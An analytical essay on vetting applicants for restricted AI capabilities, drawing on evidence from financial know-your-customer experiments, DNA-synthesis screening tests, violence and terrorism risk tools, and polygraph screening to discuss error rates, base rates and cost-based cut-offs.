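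*Know Your Scientist* (Feldman, Feldman and Anton, 2026) proposes a three-tier system that would give institutions a much larger role. In the first tier, a researcher applies through a university, company laboratory or similar institution, which confirms the person's identity and role, assesses the planned use and checks government exclusion lists. The model's host decides which institutions to trust. In the second tier, software compares the model's outputs with known pathogens and flags worrying matches for a person to review. The third tier is monitoring for suspicious patterns over a longer period.

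The later tiers depend on the purpose the applicant declares in the first. If a researcher working on an influenza vaccine generates something resembling a viral protein, a reviewer can see why and let the work continue. The same output from someone who said they were studying mitochondrial genomes, which have nothing to do with viruses, would lead to a closer review.

Vouching has an advantage over document checks because an institution has hired the researcher and can observe their work. An institution can also sponsor an independent scientist without an employer to vouch for them. Feldman and colleagues want institutions to face consequences for careless vouching. A host could withdraw access from a whole university, and hosts could share lists of banned users so that someone removed from one service could not simply join another.

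These penalties may be weaker than they appear. A university benefits from access immediately but is penalised for a bad decision only if someone discovers the misuse. A host may also hesitate to cut off thousands of innocent researchers because of one colleague. A supervisor knows a researcher's job and qualifications but may know nothing about their private plans. Feldman and colleagues concede that a well-resourced state could set up a front institution and that no access system fully solves the problem of malicious insiders.

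### How customer checks perform when researchers test them

The field evidence on financial compliance is much less favourable than its description in *Know Your Scientist* as "a proven model". Under international rules, firms that set up companies for customers must identify the true owners, so that criminals cannot hide behind anonymous companies. In the Global Shell Games experiment, Findley, Nielson and Sharman tested whether firms complied.

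In 2010 and 2011 the researchers sent more than 7,000 emails to about 3,800 firms, posing as consultants who wanted a confidential company. They randomly varied the customer's profile. The low-risk customer came from a wealthy country with little corruption. A second customer came from a highly corrupt country and worked in government procurement. A third had a nationality associated with terrorism and claimed to work for an Islamic charity in Saudi Arabia. Zimmerman, in *The Truth Behind Anonymous Shell Companies*, reports these results for firms outside the United States:

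| Customer profile | Emails | No ID required | Uncertified ID required | Certified ID required | Refused | No reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low risk | 1,118 | 8.7% | 16.5% | 18.9% | 11.1% | 44.9% |
| Corruption risk | 429 | 8.9% | 14.0% | 15.2% | 8.4% | 53.6% |
| Terrorism risk | 425 | 5.4% | 11.1% | 15.3% | 10.1% | 58.1% |

The customer who posed a corruption risk was about as likely as the low-risk customer to get an offer without any ID check, and less likely to face the full check. Firms were more cautious with the customer who had the terrorism profile, but mostly by not replying. Across the experiment, firms did not demand proper identification in 48% of replies, and in 22% they demanded no identification at all.

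Because a criminal needs only one careless firm, Findley and colleagues calculated a "Dodgy Shopping Count", the average number of firms a customer must approach to get an offer of an untraceable company. It was about 11 worldwide, more than 25 in offshore financial centres and around 10 in the mostly wealthy OECD countries. The researchers repeated the experiment in 2020 and 2021, after a decade of new transparency rules, and found a worldwide count of about 10. This small decline may mean little because the two rounds used different pools of firms, but there was no sign that untraceable companies had become harder to get.

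The researchers also tested banks by setting up 12 real companies with different risk profiles and asking about 5,000 banks for accounts. *Banking bad?* (Findley, Nielson and Sharman, 2024) found that banks barely distinguished between high-risk and low-risk companies. About a third of the replies that asked for documents did not specify that the company's true owner had to be identified, according to *Researchers took shell companies on a global shopping trip with financial institutions* (ICIJ, 2021). The researchers attribute the results to bank staff following routines instead of judging each customer. An earlier survey by the UK regulator, described in *Behavioral Institutionalism* (Findley, Nielson and Sharman, 2021), fits this explanation. Over half the banks had skipped mandatory extra checks on high-risk customers, and some excused this because a customer was "very nice".

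These experiments measured how firms responded to an emailed enquiry, not how much money laundering the checks prevent. A bank might have investigated further before opening an account. The amount prevented is hard to estimate because successful launderers hide what they do. But David Lewis, then executive secretary of the body that sets the international rules, said in 2019 that banks' preventive measures had "a 100% failure rate" and often became a box-ticking exercise.

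The rules have created a large compliance industry, but high spending does not show that the checks work. Cost alone does not explain the failures either, since firms in poor countries often complied better than those in rich ones. Zimmerman infers from this that firms can afford to ask for proper identification.

Checks by DNA-synthesis companies have also performed badly. An industry consortium began addressing the risk in 2009 and the US health department followed in 2010, according to EBRC's *Strengthening a Safe and Secure Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening Ecosystem* (2025). For *Assembling unregulated DNA segments bypasses synthesis screening* (2026), Edison, Toner and Esvelt placed test orders with 38 companies for material related to a dangerous virus or toxin. Thirty-six shipped it, and only one asked for evidence that a third party had authorised the work. All eight firms that the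 researchers later retested shipped the material, and none verified the customer's identity.

The orders were legal, so the companies had no duty to stop them. Several had noticed the dangerous sequences but shipped anyway, saying that if they demanded authorisation, customers would go to less careful competitors. Edison and colleagues report that more companies serving French researchers adopted screening tools after France's legal requirements became widely known. Similarly, an AI provider that demands strong evidence may lose business to one that accepts a company email address, unless the law or fear of a public disaster leads both to adopt stricter checks.

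### What verification can achieve without predicting anything

Identity checks can deter misuse and help investigators trace it, as Wybitul expected, even though they don't show what applicants intend. Tracing misuse depends on records, and Anthropic makes data retention a condition of enrolment, though some organisations can get an exemption for internal use. The checks are less likely to deter someone working for a foreign government that would protect them.

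Verification also makes a ban harder to escape. A banned user whom the provider knows only by email address can return within minutes under a new one. If the ban is tied to a passport, that person would have to obtain another identity or persuade someone else to apply.

Verification makes repeated attempts more expensive. Suppose a fraudulent application has a one in ten chance of success, so a fraudster needs ten attempts on average. Ten convincing identities or year-old companies cost far more than ten email addresses, which are almost free. Anthropic lets rejected applicants try again after seven days, which helps honest people who forgot a document. It could also help a fraudster learn what reviewers accept, unless Anthropic compares each new application with earlier ones from the same person or organisation.

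### Genuine credentials and false identities

Verification cannot stop a real tester who turns to crime, because their documents are genuine. Catching such a person requires predicting the misuse before approval or monitoring them afterwards.

False documents are easier to deal with, provided the reviewer contacts the supposed issuer. *Preventing a Dirty Bomb* (2022), a report by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, shows how forgeries can succeed without this check. GAO investigators used shell companies and forged licences to buy radioactive material from two US vendors, then refused the deliveries. GAO recommended that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which regulates the material, require vendors to verify such licences with the authority responsible for them. By March 2026 the commission had not done so.

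A borrowed identity is harder to detect because the document is genuine and the applicant's face matches it. An attacker can pay someone with a clean record to apply under their own name, take the selfie and then hand over the account. A video call about the applicant's work might expose a front person who knows nothing about security, but a qualified accomplice would pass.

### Test applications

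A provider can test its checks by submitting fictitious applications to itself. GAO's *Nuclear Security* (2016) describes a test of this kind on the licensing system for radioactive materials. Investigators created three companies, leased empty premises for them and applied for licences without making the sites look like working businesses. Two applications failed after officials asked hard questions during site visits. In the third case, an official accepted the company's assurances and GAO got a licence. All three applications faced the same kind of review, so reading the written procedure would not have revealed the weakness. In 2019 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission updated its guidance to require in-person visits to all unknown applicants.

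To test its checks, an AI provider could hire an outside team to submit applications from an invented researcher, testing firm and red team without telling the reviewers. If the team sent several versions of an application that differed in only one respect, such as a forged certificate, the provider could see which check caught the forgery. The provider should end each test at approval, before anyone can use the restricted capability. Genuine professionals with modest paperwork should also apply, so that the provider can see whether its checks reject legitimate applicants along with impostors.

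A few tests can expose a flaw in a scheme but cannot show that it is reliable. Suppose reviewers reject all 30 fictitious applicants. If the true chance of approving an impostor were 10%, they would still reject all 30 about 4% of the time (0.9³⁰ ≈ 0.04). The provider can therefore be about 95% confident that the chance is below 10%. Reaching the same confidence that it is below 1% would take about 300 tests without an approval, which is feasible for a broad access level but difficult for one that admits only a few specialist teams.

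People working on DNA synthesis have proposed measuring how well their industry's screening works. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Recommendations to OSTP for Gene Synthesis Screening Framework* (2025) calls for third parties to test screening in practice instead of relying on companies' statements that they comply. IFP's *How to secure the DNA supply chain* sets a target for 90% of providers to correctly identify dangerous sequences in realistic tests. Anthropic's guide to its cybersecurity programme gives target review times but no error rates. If AI providers published the share of test applications that passed their checks, outsiders could judge how well the checks work. Providers could still withhold details that would help an impostor.

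Test applications can show how often an impostor gets through, but not how many genuine professionals will misuse their access.

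## Predicting which applicants would misuse access

To keep out a genuine professional who would later misuse access, a provider has to predict what that person will do. Most of the evidence on such predictions comes from courts, prisons and psychiatric hospitals.

### Three ways to predict harm

The oldest method is unaided judgement, in which a reviewer reads the applicant's file, perhaps talks to them, and forms an opinion. One reviewer may find a fluent account of planned security work reassuring while another finds it rehearsed, and neither has to explain why.

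A statistical score replaces the opinion with a formula. Its designers look at past cases, find facts that were more common among people who reoffended, and give each fact a weight. The Violence Risk Appraisal Guide (VRAG), for instance, uses 12 such facts. Anyone who enters the same facts gets the same score.

In structured professional judgement, an expert rates each factor on a checklist, weighs the factors and decides whether the overall risk is low, moderate or high. The HCR-20, a common checklist for psychiatric patients, has 20 items.

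COMPAS is probably the best-known score. It is commercial software that American courts use in pretrial, parole and sentencing decisions. According to Dartmouth's *Court Software May Be No More Accurate than Web Survey Takers* (2018), courts had used it to assess more than a million offenders since its development in 1998. COMPAS collects 137 facts about a defendant and rates how likely they are to reoffend. Its maker, Equivant, does not disclose the formula, so defendants cannot check how those facts produced their score. COMPAS is famous for a dispute over its error rates for Black and white defendants, but researchers have also questioned its overall accuracy.

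### How accurate the tools are

Fazel, Singh and colleagues (2012), in *Use of risk assessment instruments to predict violence and antisocial behaviour*, combined 73 samples containing about 24,800 people in 13 countries, mostly offenders and psychiatric patients. Assessors had used one of nine common tools on each person. About 24% of the people offended during an average follow-up of just over four years. The review counted anyone rated moderate or high risk as flagged, and reported these results by type of tool:

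| | Tools for violence | Tools for sexual offending | Tools for any offending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Samples | 30 | 20 | 23 |
| Base rate (median) | 32% | 17% | 28% |
| Sensitivity | 92% | 88% | 41% |
| False positive rate | 64% | 66% | 20% |
| PPV (median) | 41% | 23% | 52% |
| NPV (median) | 91% | 93% | 76% |
| AUC (median) | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.66 |

The violence tools flagged 92% of the people who became violent, but they also flagged most of the people who did not. Among 1,000 people, of whom 320 will be violent, such a tool would flag about 294 of the 320 and about 435 of the other 680, or roughly 730 people in all. A provider that refused applicants at this rate would turn away nearly three-quarters of them, and most of those refused would have done no harm. Flagging only applicants rated high risk would produce fewer false alarms but miss more of the people who go on to do harm.

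The violence tools ranked people clearly better than guessing, with a median AUC of 0.72 compared with 0.5 for chance. Fazel and colleagues concluded that the tools could "roughly classify individuals at the group level" but could not safely be used to decide individual cases. They also found that statistical scores did no better than structured professional judgement.

More recent reviews have reported similar accuracy. Weber, Schnyder and colleagues (2025), in *The key role of base rates*, analysed 102 studies of four established tools, whose median AUCs ranged from 0.68 to 0.71. Ryland, Burghart and colleagues (2025), in *Risk assessment tools used at the policing stage*, reviewed 29 studies with 256,125 participants. Pooled AUCs ranged from 0.64 for intimate partner violence to 0.73, though some newer tools with sounder methods did well.

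*Violence risk assessment instruments in forensic psychiatric populations* (Ogonah et al., 2023) reviewed 50 studies of 10,460 people who had left secure psychiatric hospitals. It pooled only independent tests with at least 100 participants, because small studies and tests by a tool's own designers can give misleading results. The pooled AUCs for violent reoffending ranged from 0.64 to 0.72. The highest came from a short form of the HCR-20 that uses only its ten items about a person's history, but the difference between it and the full checklist could be due to chance.

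Ogonah and colleagues rated 49 of the 50 studies at high risk of bias, but noted that their standard, borrowed from general medicine, might be too strict for this field. A common fault was not checking calibration, which is whether the predicted risks match what happens. If a tool gives each of 100 people a 20% risk, about 20 of them should offend. A tool can rank people well and still overstate everyone's risk, but only one of the 50 studies checked calibration.

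Weber and colleagues show how a risk tool can be miscalibrated for a new population. In the sample used to build the Violence Risk Appraisal Guide (VRAG), 31% of people committed another violent offence. Recent reconviction rates for violence in Austria and Germany were between 13% and 21%, so the risks printed in the VRAG's manual are probably too high for offenders there. An AI provider could make the same mistake if it built a score from its first few hundred customers and used it on the much larger and more varied group that applies later.

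### Why a high NPV can mean little

Fazel et al. and Weber et al. both recommend using the tools mainly to identify low-risk people. A low rating was informative in the violence samples, where about 32% of people offended, compared with about 9% of those the tools had rated low risk.

But NPV also rises as harm becomes rarer, even if the tool gets no better at telling people apart. If b is the base rate, s the sensitivity and f the false positive rate, then:

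NPV = (1 − f)(1 − b) / [(1 − f)(1 − b) + (1 − s)b]

The numerator is the share of all applicants who are harmless and whom the tool clears. The last term in the denominator is the share who are misusers and whom the tool wrongly clears. That term approaches zero as b does, so NPV approaches 100% for any tool that clears at least some harmless people. Even a coin toss can have a high NPV. It flags half of each group, so s and f are both 0.5 and the formula reduces to 1 − b, the share of harmless people among all applicants.

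Weber and colleagues found that at a base rate of 2%, the Static-99R, a tool for predicting sexual reoffending, had a negative predictive value (the share of people it cleared who would not have been reconvicted) of 98.7%, compared with 98% for a coin toss. Clearance by the tool therefore lowered a person's estimated risk from 2% to about 1.3%. Its positive predictive value was 6%, so 94 of every 100 people it flagged would not have been reconvicted.

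If 99% of a provider's approved users behaved well, that would not show whether its vetting worked. The provider would also need to know how many users would have misused access if it had approved everyone.

### Whether scores beat human reviewers

*The accuracy, fairness, and limits of predicting recidivism* (Dressel and Farid, 2018) compared the COMPAS software with people recruited online who had little or no expertise in criminal justice. They read short descriptions of defendants and guessed who would reoffend. According to Privacy International's *Study finds algorithm no better than random people at predicting recidivism*, they were right 63% of the time on average, or 67% when the researchers pooled their answers, while COMPAS was right 65% of the time. A simple formula that used only age and the number of previous convictions reached 67%, so using 137 facts did not make COMPAS measurably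 more accurate than using two.

Holsinger, Lowenkamp and colleagues, in *A Rejoinder to Dressel and Farid*, interpreted the same results more favourably. They pointed out that the software was more accurate than the individual participants and about as accurate as a group of 20, although courts do not usually poll 20 people about each defendant.

Lin, Jung and colleagues (2020), in *The Limits of Human Predictions of Recidivism*, repeated the experiment and got nearly identical results under similar conditions. But algorithms beat people on three other datasets. The algorithms' lead was particularly large when participants weren't told after each answer whether they had been right. Reviewers of applications for AI access also rarely learn whether their decisions were right.

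The wider evidence also favours tools over unaided judgement. *Are risk assessment tools more accurate than unstructured judgments* (Viljoen, Goossens and colleagues, 2025) analysed 31 studies that directly compared the two, covering 45,673 judgements. The tools predicted violent, sexual and general offending significantly better, and the result held after the researchers accounted for risk of bias. An earlier overview by Viljoen, Vargen and colleagues had found that no existing review made direct comparisons, and that two-thirds of the underlying studies dated from the 1980s or earlier.

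A more accurate prediction may still change little in practice. Megan Stevenson's *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018) studied Kentucky, where a 2011 law made risk scores a mandatory part of bail decisions. Using records of more than a million criminal cases, Stevenson found that judges changed how they set bail but released only slightly more defendants and gradually returned to their old habits. Missed court dates and crime before trial also increased. *Risk assessment tools*, a research summary from PERU at Manchester Metropolitan University, reports that a systematic review found too few good studies to establish whether using the tools reduces reoffending. An AI provider that gives its reviewers a score should therefore record how often they override it and what happens when they do.

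### Predicting terrorism

Terrorism is more like the misuse that AI providers fear than ordinary reoffending is, because it is rare and deliberate, and one person can hurt a great many others. It is also much harder to study than ordinary reoffending.

Australia assesses terrorist offenders with a structured-judgement checklist called VERA-2R, including when it considers detaining them after their sentences end. The checklist has 34 factors covering the person's beliefs, social contacts, intentions, history, capacity, motives, and protective influences such as a family that rejects violence. Another 11 indicators cover background matters such as mental disorder. The assessor rates each of the 34 factors as low, moderate or high, then judges the overall risk without adding up the ratings.

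*Testing the Reliability, Validity and Equity of Terrorism Risk Assessment Instruments*, which Corner and Taylor wrote for the Australian government in 2020, evaluated VERA-2R and a second tool, Radar. The report became public in 2023 through a freedom-of-information request. Corner and Taylor found more than 1,500 variables that researchers had statistically linked to radicalisation and violent extremism. The only themes that recurred consistently were social networks, being male and being young. VERA-2R covered 14.2% of the variables and Radar covered 5.9%. Much of the evidence cited in the tools' manuals consisted of theoretical claims, second-hand citations and media articles.

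Corner and Taylor then had assessors apply the tools to written case descriptions. VERA-2R predicted outcomes poorly and Radar predicted them well, but with both tools, assessors who rated the same cases disagreed too much. Radar's result is weaker support for checklists than it appears, because its assessors seem to have relied on their own knowledge and experience instead of the tool. Radar's definition of risk was also vague enough to cover a wider range of outcomes. Corner and Taylor cautioned that results would probably differ outside an experiment.

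Belton and Cherney (2024), in *Testing the application of violent extremism risk assessment to individuals*, applied VERA-2R to 50 people who had radicalised in Australia, using an average of 29 sources per case, often including court records. They counted 37 of the 50 as violent, a category that included people who had planned attacks. Their percentages correspond to the following numbers of people:

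| | Violent | Non-violent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rated high risk | 21 | 4 | 25 |
| Rated low or moderate risk | 16 | 9 | 25 |
| Total | 37 | 13 | 50 |

VERA-2R's PPV was 84% and its NPV 36%, the reverse of the usual pattern, because 74% of the sample was violent. In Section 1's hypothetical batch of 100 applicants, 10 of whom would misuse access, a test with VERA-2R's sensitivity of 57% and false positive rate of 31% would have a PPV of about 17% and an NPV of about 94%. With so few cases, the margin of error on VERA-2R's AUC of 0.63 ran from 0.46 to 0.81, so the result is compatible with guessing.

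Paramilitary or explosives training was more common among the non-violent extremists (six of 13) than among the violent ones (five of 37). Those with training tended to be leaders, travel organisers or producers of manuals. The numbers are small, but they are a reason not to treat dangerous skills as a sign that someone personally intends violence. This matters even more in cybersecurity, where penetration testers are paid for their skill at breaking into systems.

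Belton and Cherney found good agreement between assessors, unlike Corner and Taylor. This is probably because Belton and Cherney did the ratings themselves, after attending the same three-day course, and worked from the same unusually full records. Agreement would probably be lower in a scheme with dozens of reviewers and applications that contain little information.

Brouillette-Alarie, Hassan and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability and Validity of Risk Assessment Tools for Violent Extremism*, also found high agreement between assessors in research settings but disappointing results in one of the two field studies. The review covered 20 studies published by the end of 2021, with six tools and 1,106 participants. None tested whether a tool could predict violence, because every study that compared scores with violence used cases where the outcome was already known at the time of assessment.

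Hindsight makes prediction seem easier than it is. After an attack, investigators search the attacker's life for grievances, contacts and preparations, and find far more warning signs than anyone had noticed beforehand. Nobody searches as thoroughly through the lives of people who had similar grievances and did nothing. Scores on one risk assessment tool, the TRAP-18, had a strong pooled correlation with violence (0.62), but results varied widely between studies, and all the studies were retrospective. A 2016 review found no substantial evidence for recommending one tool over another, and Brouillette-Alarie and colleagues reached much the same conclusion nearly a decade later.

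### What carries over to AI applicants

AI providers would face the same problems with less data. Fazel and colleagues' samples contained nearly 5,900 people who had offended. Suppose an AI provider has approved 10,000 users and one in 1,000 misuses access. Even if it catches every misuser, it has only ten cases to learn from. If it compares those ten with everyone else on 100 characteristics unrelated to misuse, about five will look statistically significant by chance.

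A provider will not catch every user who misuses access. A user can copy an exploit and deploy it months later from another computer, and the victim may never learn where it came from. The provider could use account bans as its measure of misuse, but then its tool would predict bans rather than misuse. If the provider watches users from some countries more closely, it will ban more of them, and the tool will rate applicants from those countries as riskier. Studies of reoffending have a similar weakness because they often rely on arrests or convictions, but police and courts at least investigate crimes that victims report.

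Predicting misuse also runs into the selective-labels problem, in which a decision-maker learns the outcome only for the people it approved. Suppose 200 hobbyists without an employer apply, and reviewers approve only ten, because well-known researchers vouched for them by telephone. Nobody records the references, and all ten hobbyists behave well. A score trained on these records would rate having no employer as harmless, although the evidence comes only from hobbyists with exceptional references. If reviewers had refused all 200, there would be no data on how such hobbyists behave, and the provider could keep refusing them indefinitely without finding out whether it was right.

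Researchers studying courts can partly infer how detained defendants would have behaved if released, because judges differ in strictness. If cases reach judges more or less at random, a lenient judge will release some defendants whom a strict judge would have detained, and researchers can see what those defendants do. A provider could likewise assign applications to reviewers at random and study how users behave when only its more lenient reviewers would have approved them. It could also give borderline applicants a lower access level and observe how they use it. Neither method would reveal much about people whom every reviewer would refuse, and a patient attacker could behave well at the lower level to qualify for the higher one.

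Precautions can also make it hard to tell whether a prediction was right. Ogonah and colleagues note that when staff manage a high-risk patient closely and no violence follows, the prediction may have been wrong or the management may have worked. A provider faces the same uncertainty if it approves a doubtful applicant under strict monitoring and no misuse follows.

Providers also know little about each applicant. Fazel and colleagues report that risk assessments typically take a multidisciplinary team many hours, and Belton and Cherney had court records for most of their cases. A reviewer at an AI company has an application form, an identity document and some evidence of professional work, and may have only days to decide.

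Dressel and Farid found that two facts predicted reoffending as well as 137 did, but one of the two was the number of previous convictions. Most professionals applying for a security tool presumably have none, so that number would not help to rank most of them. The other fact was age, which would be a crude reason to refuse someone. The three recurring themes in Corner and Taylor's review are no more useful, because many harmless people in cybersecurity are young, male and in contact with hackers.

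Applicants can also adapt to the test. COMPAS uses facts that defendants can't change, such as their age and past convictions, but applicants for AI access can choose what to write about their work. If a provider gives weight to public credit for finding a software flaw, an attacker can find and report a minor one. A government can select an employee whose history fits the criteria. A score that worked on last year's applicants may therefore become less accurate once people learn what raises it, and the most determined attackers will adapt first. Facts that are hard to fake should remain useful for longer.

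### What prediction can still contribute

These problems are good reasons not to refuse people on a score alone, but they do not make unaided judgement more accurate. A provider that rejects formal prediction will still have reviewers who find some applicants suspicious, and the direct comparisons suggest that their impressions will usually be less accurate than a tool's. That evidence comes from studies of offenders and patients, so it may not hold for security professionals. Even so, with a checklist, reviewers all consider the same matters and record their ratings.

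A provider can test part of such a checklist without any data on misuse. It can give the same 100 applications to pairs of reviewers who work separately and count how often they agree. If one reviewer in a pair regularly approves people whom the other refuses, the outcome depends on which reviewer gets the application, and the provider can rewrite the vague items. Agreement would not prove that the reviewers are right, since two people can share a prejudice.

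Prediction is also easier to justify when being flagged leads to another check instead of a refusal. A provider might approve low-risk applicants quickly and ask the others for a video call or a reference from a client. A harmless applicant who is flagged then loses an hour instead of access to a tool they need for work. Fazel and colleagues similarly suggest using prediction to screen out low-risk people and look more carefully at the rest. This approach also suits the terrorism checklists, which Brouillette-Alarie and colleagues consider useful reminders of what to examine, despite the lack of evidence that they predict violence.

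Applicants' past behaviour on the provider's own service may be the most promising information. Shah and colleagues suggested reading a user's past queries, and the criminal-justice evidence gives this some support, since the number of previous convictions and the historical items of the HCR-20 predict comparatively well. An attempt to get a model to attack a hospital's network is much more direct evidence than an applicant's age or employer. The provider also has its own records of this behaviour, which are harder for an applicant to falsify than a description of planned work.

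Providers do not appear to have published any test of how well past use predicts later misuse, and there are reasons to expect errors. A penetration tester's ordinary requests can look like an intruder's, so a history of blocked exploit requests may only show that someone needed vetted access. Attempts to deceive the safeguards, or to attack systems without permission, would be better evidence. An attacker can also keep one account clean for the application and use another provider or an open-weight model for everything else. Past conduct is therefore most useful for judging an established customer who asks for a higher access level, and least useful for judging someone with a new account.

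## Setting the cut-off when misuse is rare

A provider that can score applicants' risk well still has to decide how high a score justifies refusing access. Misuse is probably rare among applicants, so even a low error rate can lead the provider to wrongly refuse far more people than there are misusers.

### One hundred thousand applicants

In a hypothetical scheme, 100,000 people apply for access, and 10 of them would misuse it. The vetting has a sensitivity of 80% and a false positive rate of 10%, which is better than is usual for risk tools in courts and hospitals.

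| | Would misuse access | Would not misuse access | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged and refused | 8 | 9,999 | 10,007 |
| Not flagged and approved | 2 | 89,991 | 89,993 |
| Total | 10 | 99,990 | 100,000 |

The PPV is 8 in 10,007, or about 0.08%, so more than 99.9% of the people the provider refuses are harmless. Vetting still reduces the share of people who would misuse access about 4.5-fold, from one in 10,000 applicants to about one in 45,000 of those approved.

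The share of correct decisions doesn't help in judging the scheme, because it counts a wrongful refusal and a wrongful grant as equally bad, and hardly anyone thinks they are. By that measure, approving everyone would be better than vetting, since it would be right 99.99% of the time rather than about 90%.

### From costs to a cut-off

Suppose an applicant has a probability p of misusing access. Let H be the harm a misuser would do with it, and L the loss from refusing someone harmless, including the loss to anyone whose software that person would have made safer. Approving the applicant has an expected harm of p × H, and refusing has an expected loss of (1 − p) × L. The provider should refuse when

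p × H > (1 − p) × L

Only the ratio of H to L matters. Call it R, the number of wrongful refusals that preventing one misuse is worth. A provider that would turn away up to 10,000 harmless people to stop one misuse has an R of 10,000. Dividing both sides of the rule by p × L gives

R > (1 − p) / p

The right-hand side is the number of harmless people for each misuser among applicants with that level of risk. When p is small, the rule amounts to refusing anyone whose risk is above about 1/R. With an R of 10,000, the cut-off is about 1 in 10,000. No reviewer can tell by reading a file whether someone's risk is 1 in 5,000 or 1 in 20,000, and a checklist that rates risk as "low", "moderate" or "high" is too coarse to help.

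In the example, the vetting sorts applicants into only two groups. The flagged group has 9,999 harmless people and 8 misusers, or about 1,250 to one, so refusing them is worthwhile only if R is above 1,250. The approved group has 89,991 harmless people and 2 misusers, or about 45,000 to one, so approving them is worthwhile only if R is below 45,000. Vetting therefore beats treating everyone the same only if R is between these two values. If R is lower, the provider should approve everyone, and if it is higher, the provider should refuse everyone.

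The next table gives the total cost of each policy at three values of R, counting one wrongful refusal as one unit.

| R | Approve everyone | Refuse those flagged | Refuse everyone | Cheapest policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 5,000 | 10,999 | 99,990 | Approve everyone |
| 10,000 | 100,000 | 29,999 | 99,990 | Refuse those flagged |
| 100,000 | 1,000,000 | 209,999 | 99,990 | Refuse everyone |

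With a graded score, the provider can also move the cut-off, and it should judge each move by how many more harmless people are refused for each additional misuser stopped. Suppose a stricter cut-off raises sensitivity to 90% and the false positive rate to 20%. A provider with an R of 5,000 should keep the original cut-off, because the stricter one stops only one more misuser and wrongly refuses 9,999 more people. The provider could miss this by looking only at the average. The stricter cut-off refuses 19,998 harmless people to stop nine misusers, an average of 2,222 each, which is well below 5,000.

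Some releases, such as the initial one of GPT-6 Cyber, come close to refusing everyone. A small group of approved customers is fairly safe just because it is small. If a provider picked 50 customers at random from the invented applicants, the chance of including at least one misuser would be about 0.5%. But the provider would also leave out nearly everyone who could have put the model to good use.

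### When misusers prepare

Screening can reach a sensitivity of 80% only if most misusers look different from other applicants, and some will take care not to. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes an attacker who broke into and extorted two companies, and who also claimed to have earned legitimate bug-bounty payments of $2,000 and $5,000 from them. Someone like that could show a reviewer a genuine record of responsible security work.

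If preparation of this kind cuts sensitivity to 30%, the vetting flags only three of the ten misusers, along with the same 9,999 harmless people. It now wrongly refuses about 3,300 people for each misuse it prevents. The other seven misusers are approved, one for every 12,900 or so harmless people approved. Vetting therefore helps in a narrower range of cases, where one misuse does as much harm as about 3,300 to 12,900 wrongful refusals.

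The ends of the band follow from the base rate b, the sensitivity s and the false positive rate f:

lower end = f(1 − b) / (s × b)

upper end = (1 − f)(1 − b) / ((1 − s) × b)

The ratio of the band's upper end to its lower end depends only on how well the vetting tells people apart, because b cancels out. The upper end is 36 times the lower at 80% sensitivity, but less than four times at 30%. When the band is wide, a provider can misjudge R severely and still be right to vet, but when it is narrow, the provider has to know R quite precisely.

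With the error rates Fazel and colleagues found for tools that predict violence, the band would run from about 7,000 to 45,000, and the scheme would deny access to about 64,000 harmless people in order to stop nine misusers.

### What a refused applicant can still use

How much an applicant loses by being refused depends on what they can still use. Someone who fails the vetting usually keeps access to the public model, including any fallback to a weaker model when safeguards block a request. Fable's fallback covers offensive cybersecurity as well as biology, according to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*.

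Suppose that preventing a misuse saves $10 million and that a harmless applicant left with no model loses $10,000. R is then 1,000, just below the original band, and the provider should approve everyone. If a fallback model preserves 80% of the value, the loss drops to $2,000, R rises to 5,000, and vetting becomes the best policy. If the fallback preserves 99%, the loss is only $100, R is 100,000, and the provider should give nobody the restricted version, because hardly anyone needs it.

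Misusers can also fall back on the weaker model. If it lets an attacker do half the damage, refusal prevents only $5 million of harm, and R is half as large. A fallback strengthens the case for refusal only if it preserves a larger share of the benefit to harmless users than of the harm misusers can do.

The loss, L, differs between professions, and an average doesn't show this. WinBuzzer (2026) reported at Fable's launch that more than 95% of sessions involved no fallback. But Anthropic tells people doing cybersecurity work on Fable to expect high fallback rates, and virologists face the same problem, so a provider should estimate L separately for each profession.

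Mild consequences for flagged users can justify a low cut-off. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) explains that the Astra model refuses a broader range of risky cybersecurity requests from accounts the company assesses as higher risk. Those users can still use the model for everything else, so a mistaken assessment does little harm to most of them. The consequences were even milder early that year, when people whose requests OpenAI had rerouted could regain the stronger model by joining its trusted-access scheme, which for a legitimate user meant passing an identity check.

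### Why the answer differs for cybersecurity and biology

Cybersecurity and biology differ in R and in where the band lies. A biological attack could kill far more people than most cyberattacks, which raises R. But fewer people probably want to carry one out, and a lower base rate moves the whole band up, because vetting then turns away more harmless people for each misuser it stops. A state programme that applies through a real laboratory would also be hard to detect, which would lower the vetting's sensitivity and narrow the band.

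Applied to cybersecurity, the original example gives a band of 1,250 to 45,000. If a misuse does $20 million of damage and a wrongful refusal costs $2,000, R is 10,000, well within that band. For biology, if only one in 100,000 applicants would misuse access and sensitivity is 30%, the band runs from about 33,000 to 129,000. If a misuse would do $10 billion of damage and refusing a scientist costs $50,000, R is 200,000, which is above the band, so the provider should approve nobody.

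But a would-be attacker still has to grow and release a pathogen. If only one attempt in ten succeeded, the expected damage would be $1 billion and R would be 20,000, which is below the band. The same rule would then mean approving everyone. Nobody knows the chance of success to within a factor of ten, and the top of the biology band is less than four times the bottom, so a plausible correction to this one input can move R from one side of the band to the other.

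With so much uncertainty, it makes sense to start with a strict cut-off in biology, because a provider can later grant access it refused but can't undo an outbreak. Anyone who gives catastrophes extra weight, beyond their expected harm, should also use a higher R. But delay also does irreversible harm to patients who would have benefited from faster research, and moving the cut-off does little to resolve this conflict. Vetting that a front laboratory would find harder to pass would help more, since higher sensitivity widens the band.

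### The polygraph precedent

The US government had the same problem when it used polygraphs to look for spies among its own staff. The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) reviewed the evidence, with particular attention to screening at the Department of Energy's laboratories. The panel imagined 10,000 employees, 10 of them spies, and a test with an AUC of 0.90, which it considered better than a polygraph could achieve in the field. It compared two thresholds, a "suspicious" one that flags most spies and a "friendly" one that flags few loyal employees.

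| Threshold | Spies who fail | Loyal employees who fail | Spies who pass | Loyal employees who pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suspicious | 8 | 1,598 | 2 | 8,392 |
| Friendly | 2 | 39 | 8 | 9,951 |

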